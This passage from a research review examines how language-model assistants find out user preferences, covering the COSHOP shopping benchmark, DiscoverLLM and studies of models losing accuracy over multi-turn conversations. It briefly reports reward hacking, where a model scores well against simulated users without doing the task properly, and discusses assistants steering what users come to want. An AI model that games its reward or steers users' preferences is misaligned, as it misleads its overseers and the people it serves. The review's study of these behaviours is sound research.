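The study supports the modest claim that ordinary shoppers can't answer every question about a sweater. It is weaker evidence that examples and explanations produce real preferences, because any written answer counted as a preference. The study didn't test whether participants would give the same answer a week later, or whether that answer would affect what they bought. It also didn't include a group that was asked the question again without examples or explanations, and some people might have answered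 on a second try anyway.

The count may also be too low, because the researchers treated "I don't care" as a settled preference when a participant said it at the start, but as a failure of the explanation when the participant said it after reading one. A person who learns what a raglan shoulder is and decides that it doesn't matter has surely reached a view.

### A shopper who learns during the conversation

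Saracay and colleagues then built COSHOP, a benchmark in which the simulated user starts out knowing only a few of their own preferences. It covers clothes from the retailer H&M, films from the rating site MovieLens and books from Goodreads, with 100 users for each. Every user is based on a real person's records, and the target is the last item that person bought or rated highly.

The target's attributes define what the user wants. A sweater or other garment has about 37 relevant attributes on average, and a film or book about 88. The user begins with between two and four of them on average. After each message from the assistant, the user's awareness can grow:

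aware after = aware before + attributes that the message raises in a suitable way

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b plays the user and sees only the preferences that the user is aware of so far. Questions are suitable only for search attributes. When the assistant shows an item, the user becomes aware of their preferences about the search and experience attributes that the assistant mentions in describing it. An explanation does the same for search and credence attributes.

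The conversation lasts up to five turns. The assistant then searches the catalog at greater length and writes a report that recommends five items. The user picks one based on the preferences they have formed by then, and the run succeeds only if they pick the target. An assistant can fail by leaving the target out of its report, or by including it but leaving the user unable to recognize it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received every preference at the start, and 27.6% of the time when it worked with a user who was only partly aware of their preferences. So it could search the catalog well enough when it knew what to look for.

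The task was much harder for GPT-5.2 when the user couldn't state some preferences even if asked. The model succeeded 57.0% of the time in a version where the user could state any preference when asked, and 27.7% of the time with the three kinds of attribute.

The table gives three percentages for each model: the share of the target's attributes on which the user had a preference by the end, how often the target was among the five recommendations, and how often the user picked it.

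| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54 → 49 → 42 | 40 → 48 → 46 | 38 → 21 → 20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46 → 65 → 56 | 28 → 23 → 21 | 24 → 6 → 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 → 45 → 37 | 24 → 36 → 35 | 25 → 14 → 11 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48 → 32 → 26 | 21 → 24 → 23 | 19 → 10 → 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 → 44 → 33 | 19 → 20 → 15 | 18 → 3 → 1 |

No model helped users form more than 54% of their preferences. GPT-4.1 mini, the oldest of the five models and one of the smaller ones, helped users form the largest share in every domain and had the highest average success rate, 36%. GPT-5.2 had a higher success rate with clothes, where it searched far more of the catalog.

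Saracay and colleagues emphasize the cases in which the assistant found the target but the user didn't pick it, but these account for only a few percentage points. In most failures, the assistant never found the target because it didn't know enough about what the user wanted.

The scoring is also strict. If the target is a gray crew-neck sweater and the user picks a nearly identical one, the run counts as a failure.

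### What the assistants did with their five turns

All five models asked questions and showed items, but the median number of technical explanations was zero for each. This is surprising because their instructions included a summary of the three kinds of attribute, which apparently covered preferences that need an explanation.

The two larger models also tended to end conversations early. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two of the five turns allowed. It then looked through a median of about 190 items on its own, but this couldn't make up for preferences the user hadn't formed.

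About 20% of GPT-5.2's questions were requests to confirm something the user had already said. One user wanted a popular ensemble film from the 1970s or 1980s with a strong adult female lead and only mild action. GPT-5.2's questions covered how strict the female-lead requirement was, whether "mystery/thriller" was essential or just a strong preference, and whether the user really wanted comedy.

Saracay and colleagues see these questions as wasted, and in COSHOP they are, since the user wants one particular film and none of its attributes matters more than another. They might be useful with a real person, because an assistant that can't find a film that meets every requirement has to know which one to give up, and asking how strict each one is would be a sensible way to find out. However, GPT-5.2 asked so many of these questions at once that a real user might well have stopped answering.

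In 35% of its conversations, GPT-4.1 mini showed an item that fitted what the user had said, then described the same attributes again when the user asked for more detail. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed items that weren't in the catalog in 47% of its conversations, and gpt-oss-120b did so in 31%.

To measure the effect of better descriptions, the researchers replaced the assistant's item descriptions with automatic ones that listed every attribute in the catalog. For GPT-4.1 mini, the share of preferences the user formed rose from 44% to 61%, and success rose from 36% to 46%. For gpt-oss-120b, success rose from 19% to 30%.

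The gain is real within the benchmark, but the simulated user takes in dozens of attributes from one description and forms a preference on every experience attribute in the list, while real shoppers skim. Saracay and colleagues rightly complain that when simulated users can answer anything, the best strategy is to bombard them with questions. Their rules limit the number of questions and items but don't seem to penalize long descriptions, so an assistant trained on COSHOP might learn to give people too many specifications.

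Giving the models the user's earlier purchases or ratings didn't help. The researchers say that neither of the two models they tried gained significantly, but this understates how much worse GPT-4.1 mini did. Its average success fell from 36% to 24%, and its users formed fewer preferences in every domain. Perhaps it relied on the history and explored less in the conversation.

### How realistic the shopper is

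In COSHOP, one suitable message is enough to form a preference, and the user never changes or forgets it. Saracay and colleagues point out that both assumptions make their users easier to work with than real people, but the models still did badly.

The researchers couldn't ask the original shoppers which questions they could have answered, so they worked backward from purchases to sort the attributes. If someone bought red clothes far more often than expected from the catalog, the researchers labeled color a search attribute for that person. If the person bought red about as often as expected, they labeled it an experience attribute. They labeled an attribute credence if the person's choice was rare in the catalog or was one the person made less often than expected.

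What people buy doesn't show which preferences they can put into words. All 100 clothes shoppers have to see examples before they can say whether they want something waterproof, all 100 film viewers need examples before they know whether they want martial arts, and all 100 readers need an explanation before they can have a preference about the author. Most people could answer these questions immediately.

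On average, a question can bring out only about 17% of the preferences about clothes and 9% to 10% of those about films and books. The fall from 57.0% to 27.7% therefore shows how badly GPT-5.2 does when questions can bring out very few preferences. It doesn't measure how many preferences questions would fail to bring out in real shoppers. The sweater study could have helped to estimate that number, but it covered only ten attributes.

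The researchers' updates to the user's awareness are also noisy. When gpt-oss-120b identifies which attributes the assistant's messages raise, it is correct for 94% of the items shown but only 74% of the questions, so an assistant may ask a good question and get no credit for it. These errors probably don't explain GPT-5.2's fall, because they should lower scores at least as much in the version where the assistant can learn every preference by asking. When the researchers avoided the problem by making models name each attribute formally, scores dropped sharply because the models invented names that weren't in the catalog.

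The simulated shopper's target is fixed before the conversation starts, and everything the user comes to want is already an attribute of it. So the shopper doesn't really construct preferences either, although Saracay and colleagues use that word. This is closer to the economists' view, in which the preference exists and the person needs help to see it.

### Finding out by looking at drafts

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) make a similar assumption in *DiscoverLLM* and explicitly call it discovery rather than construction. Their simulated users want a piece of writing or a drawing, and each user's preferences form a tree from broad to specific. A user may start by knowing only that they want a poem with an animal in it. The branch under "animal" leads to "pet" and then to "cat".

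The user can discover a preference only after discovering the broader one above it, and can't ask for anything they haven't discovered yet. If the assistant asks "What type of pet?", the user doesn't know. If it asks about a cat, or writes a poem with a cat in it, the user realizes they wanted a cat.

Near misses, which are related options such as a dog, also help. Each one adds 0.25 to a score. When the score passes a random threshold between 0 and 1, the preference moves one step, either from undiscovered to vague or from vague to clear. Three near misses in one reply therefore have a 75% chance of moving it one step. A user whose preference is still vague might say, "Maybe a smaller animal?"

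Kim and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, on conversations with these users. A reply earned one point for each preference it helped the user discover and lost up to one point for being too long. In creative writing, the best version of Qwen uncovered 45% of the preferences that counted toward the score. The original model uncovered 35%, or 39% when instructed to help users work out what they wanted. Llama improved in creative writing and drawing but not in technical writing.

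The original Qwen nearly always wrote one draft and kept revising it. In one example, the user was vaguely unhappy with a story's setting, and the original model changed minor details. The trained model offered three different directions, and the user discovered they wanted a cyberpunk setting with stolen technology.

CollabLLM, which was trained to ask clarifying questions, uncovered fewer preferences in all three tasks than the Llama model without that training. This fits the argument that questions are little use to someone who doesn't yet know what they want. But the result is also partly due to the simulation's rules, which don't let the simulated user form a preference by thinking about a question, such as deciding on a cat when asked "What type of pet?"

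Kim and colleagues also tested the trained Qwen with 75 people, who each wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of three assistants. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the original model with instructions. Each group probably had 25 people, and if so, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person.

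Participants were also happier with the trained model early in the conversation, and several said it seemed to anticipate what they wanted. Others found its options overwhelming or rather standardized. The results are encouraging, but they don't establish that the training makes people much more satisfied.

The same conversations give some evidence on whether preferences change. Kim and colleagues found a genuine reversal in only 4 of the 75, such as a switch from fantasy to something "grounded in reality". That is fewer than research on constructed preferences might suggest. However, the task took about 15 minutes and little depended on it. People also checked only the candidates that a language model had picked out, so the count leaves out any reversals the model missed.

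### When helping becomes steering

An assistant that helps a user form a preference also influences what that preference is. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant has more power over what a user comes to want when the user starts with no direction, but their model does not cover this case. In both simulations, the assistant can lead users only toward things they were already disposed to like.

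Doctors have long faced this problem. Slovic discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who criticized the idea that a doctor respects a patient's autonomy by giving information and leaving the decision to the patient. If the patient forms a preference in response to how the doctor describes the options, the doctor has helped make the decision. MacLean thought doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but he had no simple rule for how.

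The assistant also influences the hiker's choice by staying silent. If it never mentions that boots come in different widths, the hiker will choose by price and color. So we can't distinguish helping from steering by whether the assistant had any influence.

It may depend on whether the user can check the advice against something they already care about. The hiker wants to avoid falling, so they can ask whether deep lugs would help on the trails they walk. A shop's assistant could still mislead them, even if everything it said were true, by explaining only the attributes on which the shop's most expensive boots do well. But the hiker or a reviewer could compare the explanation with the goal of avoiding falls and see that something important was missing.

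The person who wants a "unique" essay has much less to check a draft against. If the first draft is intimate and confessional, they may come to like that tone because it is the one they saw. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that people find it hard to move away from a complete, polished result. Several rough, clearly different openings would probably steer this user less than one finished essay, though the assistant still decides which openings to show.

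Researchers could measure steering directly by giving similar users the same request, randomly varying which options or explanations come first, and checking whether the users end up wanting different things. They could also ask users a week later whether they still hold the preference. Neither study did this. High satisfaction doesn't rule out steering, because a skillfully steered user may be very satisfied.

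OpenAI's rule against treating a predicted choice as the user's own gives some protection here. The rule is harder to apply when the user's answer depends on how the question is asked, as it did for the gamblers in Las Vegas. An assistant that noticed a user's answers conflicting could point this out and let the user decide which one to follow, instead of asking in whichever way produced the answer it expected.

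## Do these failures show a gap in adaptive reasoning?

Tsaknakis and colleagues conclude that language models have "critical gaps in adaptive reasoning", but they don't define adaptive reasoning. A failure to adapt could mean that a model ignores what a user's latest choice of flight reveals, asks every user the same five questions, or can't explain a proof without algebra. These failures have different causes, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

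### What "adaptive reasoning" could mean

Adaptive reasoning could mean revising a belief when new evidence arrives. The flight test by Qiu and colleagues measures this most directly, because a program calculates what the model should have learned from each choice. Most of the models learned very little from the later choices. 20 Questions requires the same ability. Tsaknakis and colleagues include the game to test how well a model forms and updates hypotheses, so they probably have a similar meaning in mind.

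Adaptive reasoning could also mean changing the next question based on an answer. In experiments by Bose and colleagues, a prompted Llama 3.1 8B did this only 17% to 29% of the time. But this ability may matter less than it seems. CollabLLM changed its questions more often and still served users poorly. Pep did almost as well with randomly picked questions as with its usual method of choosing them.

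Adaptive reasoning could also mean solving the task differently for different people, as a tutor might use equations with one student and drawings with another. *PrefDisco* tests this by giving models the user's preferences and checking whether they still solve the problem. Accuracy fell by about three percentage points, but the length of the profile might have distracted the models. The other experiments provide little evidence about this ability, so the argument below mostly concerns revising beliefs and asking questions.

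### The argument

The case for a gap rests on five premises, each of which rules out a simpler explanation:

1. Models do worse when they have to find preferences than when they receive them.
2. They could have found the preferences in the turns they had.
3. The scoring, the judge and the simulated user don't explain the shortfall.
4. Ignorance of what people usually want doesn't explain it.
5. Large and recent models have the same problem.

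### Receiving preferences and finding them

Strong evidence supports the first premise. In COSHOP, the shopping benchmark by Saracay and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received every preference and 27.6% when it had to learn them by talking to the user. CUPID and the summarization task by Tsaknakis and colleagues show smaller gaps in the same direction.

GPT-4.1 mini is an exception. It found the right film or book only 17% of the time when given every preference (the oracle condition), but users picked the right one 33% of the time after a conversation with it. In nearly half of the oracle runs, it kept searching the catalog and never made a recommendation. An oracle condition can therefore underestimate a model for reasons unrelated to preferences.

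A more serious objection is that any assistant, however well it reasons, will do worse with less information. Even the Bayesian Assistant in the flight test was right only 58% of the time after one choice. Doing worse with less information shows a failure of reasoning only if the model could have learned more from the information it had.

The comparison also varies the number of turns, because a model that is given every preference usually gets them in one message, while a model that has to find them gets them over several. Models may do worse in multi-turn conversations whatever the topic.

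### The same task, whole or in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting each of 600 fully stated tasks from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one task, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then adds at most one fact per turn.

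The user eventually supplies every fact whether or not the assistant asks, so the assistant doesn't have to discover anything. But it may have to revise its answer. For example, if the user mentions the melting last, the correct answer changes from three hours to five.

The researchers tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. In each conversation, the model received the original task, its pieces as a bulleted list in one message, or its pieces over several turns. The table gives average scores out of 100, calculated from the published results. The summaries row covers only 13 of the models.

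| Task | Original | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Querying a database | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Giving commands to software | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Writing a caption for a table | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Summarizing documents | 22 | 21 | 14 |

Models scored 39% lower on average when the pieces of a task were spread over several turns than when they received the original task. They scored only about 5% lower when the pieces came in one message, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Laban and colleagues write that every model got worse on every task, but the one exception in their results is Cohere's Command A, which scored 27.7 on captions with the original task and 27.9 with the pieces spread over several turns.

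In a smaller experiment with 31 tasks, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had the same trouble even when the user split a task into just two messages.

The models could often still solve the tasks. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and compared each model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th). Scores in the good runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points.

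They found that models tend to answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then rely on those early answers even after the user has supplied the real details. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. Their replies were 33% longer on average, and the researchers found that longer replies tend to contain more assumptions.

### Whether the models fail to change their minds

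In another experiment, the user repeated all the pieces in one message at the end of the conversation. GPT-4o's average score rose from 59 to 77 with this recap, but the model averaged 91 when it received the same list at the start of a new conversation. GPT-4o-mini averaged 67 after the recap and 84 in a new conversation.

The model has the same facts in both cases, but after the recap it also has its own earlier answers, which seem to hurt its performance. This is some of the best evidence that models have trouble revising their beliefs. It also supports advice from Laban's team, reported in The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, that if a conversation goes wrong, the user should ask the model to summarize all the requests and start again with that summary.

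The multi-turn study therefore partly supports the claim about adaptive reasoning, but it suggests the problem is less specific to preferences. A model that sticks to three hours after being told that the snowballs melt is failing to account for new information, rather than misjudging what kind of person the user is.

The general drop in performance during conversation probably doesn't fully explain the preference test results. If Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate in COSHOP had fallen by the average 39%, it would have gone from 94% to about 58%, but it actually fell to 28%. This comparison is rough because the tasks are very different.

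The summarization task by Tsaknakis and colleagues is a better comparison because both conditions involve a conversation. Success averaged 73% with the passive user and 95% with the active one, who told the model what was wrong with a draft. The average stopping turn was 4.8 in both conditions, but that average counts failed runs as ten turns, so successful runs must have taken about three turns with the passive user and 4.6 with the active one.

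### A rival explanation from the same experiment

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated four of the six tasks with newer models and came to a different conclusion. They separate working out what the user wants from doing it:

P(response | conversation) = Σ P(response | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The sum covers everything the user might intend. P(response | intent) describes how the model carries out a request when it has the right intent, and P(intent | conversation) describes how it infers that intent from the conversation. Liu and colleagues argue that models remain good at carrying out requests but infer the wrong intent.

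To test this, they added a second step, in which a language model reads the conversation and writes out the user's request in full. The assistant receives only this rewritten request. Another model produced the rewriting rules by comparing failed conversations with complete versions of the same tasks, using five tasks of each type. One rule was to collect facts only from the user's messages and ignore the assistant's.

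| Model | Original | Pieces over several turns | Pieces, then rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

These are averages over the four tasks. For GPT-5.2 with the original tasks, Liu and colleagues print 92.7, but their four scores average 91.1.

Rewriting the request recovered between half and two thirds of the loss. Mem0, a memory system that stores facts from the conversation, helped much less, raising GPT-4o-mini's score from 53.6 to 56.5. The models evidently had the facts available but didn't combine them into the right request.

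Liu and colleagues go further and argue that larger models can't solve the problem, because the conversation lacks the information needed to identify what the user wants. Their own results count against this. By the end of a conversation, the user has supplied every piece of the request, and the model that rewrites the request works from that same conversation. It also has some general rules, but these don't include details such as how many snowballs melt. The information must therefore have been in the conversation, and a better model could have used it.

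The rewriting model may also have learned this particular simulated user's habits from the rules. For example, the user never says that an answer is wrong and just moves on to the next fact. Liu and colleagues note that models often mistake this for approval. They give the example of a rule to assume that the user is dissatisfied with an answer unless they explicitly approve it. Such a rule works in this benchmark, but following it could annoy a real person who got what they wanted and moved on.

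### Whether there was time to find out

The second premise holds in only some of the experiments. The evidence for it is strongest in the flight test, where the Bayesian Assistant learned far more from the same five choices than any of the models did. It also holds in 20 Questions, where the assistant has enough questions to identify the object if it asks good ones.

COSHOP seems to offer similar support. To decide how much a shopper knows at the start, Saracay and colleagues added preferences one at a time and stopped just before gpt-oss-120b could find the target. One more preference, which the shopper could state when asked, would therefore have been enough in that trial. The assistant could ask up to 20 questions, but GPT-5.2 typically asked nine.

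Clothes shoppers who talked to gpt-oss-120b started with four preferences and ended with about 18, but the model still put the target item among its five recommendations only 32% of the time. The model may not have used the additional preferences. But the trial may have used an easier test, such as whether the target appeared anywhere in up to 250 search results. Until it is clear which test the trial used, COSHOP doesn't show that one good question would have been enough.

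In *PrefDisco*, the premise fails for users like Le Thi Lan, whose 23 attributes were far too many to uncover in five questions. A low score for such users is weak evidence of how well the model reasons. The premise probably also fails for the user who wanted a story about an injured dog to give equal space to a cat in Florida.

### Whether the simulated users are to blame

The scoring and the judge can't explain all of the shortfall. The flight test uses a formula as the user, so it doesn't need a judge. In the multi-turn study, programs check most of the answers by running the code or comparing the result with a known one. This avoids the problem Tsaknakis and colleagues had with their judge, which followed its instructions in only 74% of conversations.

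The multi-turn study's scoring even favors the assistant in conversation. In the version presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Laban and colleagues explain that the assistant can answer after every turn and gets credit for its best attempt. It gets only one attempt when given the original task.

The simulated user is harder to rule out as a cause of these failures. Laban and colleagues checked several hundred conversations by hand and found errors in fewer than 5%, and errors that hurt the assistant in fewer than 2%. But these checks show only that the simulated user followed its instructions, not that real people behave the way it does.

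Some of the inconsistency that Laban and colleagues attribute to the models comes from the simulated user. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is. With GPT-4o-mini's own temperature unchanged, lowering the simulated user's from 1.0 to 0.5 cut the gap between good and bad runs from 50 points to 32, though the gap was 39 at zero. For GPT-4o, the change from 1.0 to 0.5 made hardly any difference (41 points against 40).

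Real users could be easier or harder to work with than simulated ones. They can say "no, that's wrong", which the simulated user in the multi-turn study doesn't do, and the results with the active user suggest that such feedback helps a lot. But real people also forget to mention things, contradict themselves and change their minds. Laban and colleagues think their results underestimate the problem because their conversations always end with enough information to solve the task.

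People often leave details out of their requests. Laban and colleagues cite an analysis of public chat logs in which slightly and severely incomplete requests were equally common. But a person with five requirements will often give three of them at once, so revealing one fact per turn is an extreme case. The experiment with two messages partly addresses this objection, although it covered only two models and 31 tasks.

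The sweater study by Saracay and colleagues compared a simulation's assumptions with the behavior of real people. Only 28% of participants said they were very familiar with sweaters, which fits the assumption that many shoppers aren't experts. But the study doesn't show that real shoppers would succeed as rarely as the simulated ones.

Bose and colleagues found that making simulated users more cooperative increased the risk of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. A passive user gives a cleaner test of whether the model can find preferences itself, but the resulting score doesn't predict how often the model would disappoint real people.

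Training with simulated users has carried over to real people to some extent. For example, CollabLLM's training raised satisfaction among 201 people. This suggests that the simulations resemble real conversation in some ways, but it doesn't show whether assistants fail as often with real people as with simulated users. To find out, researchers could give both groups the same preferences, have them talk to the same assistant, and compare how often it succeeds.

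### Whether the models know what people usually want

The fourth premise has a strong counterexample. In experiments by Bose and colleagues, assuming average preferences without asking any questions achieved more than 70% of the improvement that a full profile would give. A prompted Llama 3.1 8B that asked five questions achieved less than a third. The prompted model never saw the profiles used to calculate that average, so its low score could reflect a lack of knowledge about average preferences rather than poor reasoning about the answers.

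The model that Bose and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning also seems to have relied on common preferences. It achieved 71% to 76% of the possible improvement in medicine and mathematics, where 5% to 8% of the attributes recurred across problems, and 55% to 71% in social situations and common sense, where 3% recurred. Bose and colleagues conclude that it had learned fixed sequences of questions that suit common patterns.

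The flight test is the best evidence that these failures show a gap in adaptive reasoning. All 624 possible users are equally likely, and the Bayesian Assistant has no information about which preferences are common. Knowing what typical travelers want wouldn't help, so a lack of that knowledge can't explain why the models did so much worse than the Bayesian Assistant. If anything, the models were too quick to assume that everyone wants a cheap flight.

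Liu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the multi-turn results. They suggest that models fall back on what an average user would want when a request is unclear, and that training larger models on similar data strengthens this tendency. This explanation fits the flight test well but the multi-turn study less well. In tasks like working out how fast Jay's snowballs melt, the model has to guess a missing fact that has no typical value, and knowing what most people want doesn't help.

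These findings are compatible. A model should start from the average when it has no evidence about a user, then move away from it after seeing the user's choices. The prompted Llama model may have estimated the average poorly, while most of the models in the flight test hardly moved away from it even after seeing five choices.

### Larger and newer models

Tsaknakis and colleagues base their claim on four small models released in 2023 and 2024, but other models have the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both did badly in COSHOP. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 lost 47% of its original score, while GPT-4o-mini lost 38%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, which reasons at length, still lost 36%.

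Laban's team also repeated their test with models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder reports that the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than these averages suggest, because they may use different baselines. The 39% compares performance on a task given in pieces over several turns with performance on the original task, while The Decoder describes the new test as comparing pieces over several turns with pieces in one message. If the 33% uses the one-message baseline, the matching figure for the older models is about 36%.

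The two repeats suggest quite different amounts of progress in programming. GPT-5.2's score on code fell by more than half, from 83 to 39, in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's fell by only a fifth, from 98 to 78. Liu and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as a standard model rather than a reasoning one, so they may have run it with little or no reasoning. If so, its result may not reflect the best it can do.

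Tests of newer models show that they lose accuracy in conversation and leave many preferences undiscovered. But the newest models in the flight test date from early 2025, and Bose and colleagues measured adaptivity only in Pep and in methods based on an 8-billion-parameter model. We therefore know much less about whether recent models still fail to learn from a user's choices or still ask different users the same questions.

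Model size alone doesn't seem to determine how well a model does on these tests. GPT-4.1 mini did better on average than GPT-5.2 in COSHOP, and training Gemma 2 9B on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses roughly doubled its accuracy in the flight test. A small model can learn to revise its guesses about a user in at least one narrow setting, so larger ones presumably can too if they are trained for it.

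*PersonaMem-v3* tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but didn't test whether they could question a new user. None of these studies tested the leading models of autumn 2026.
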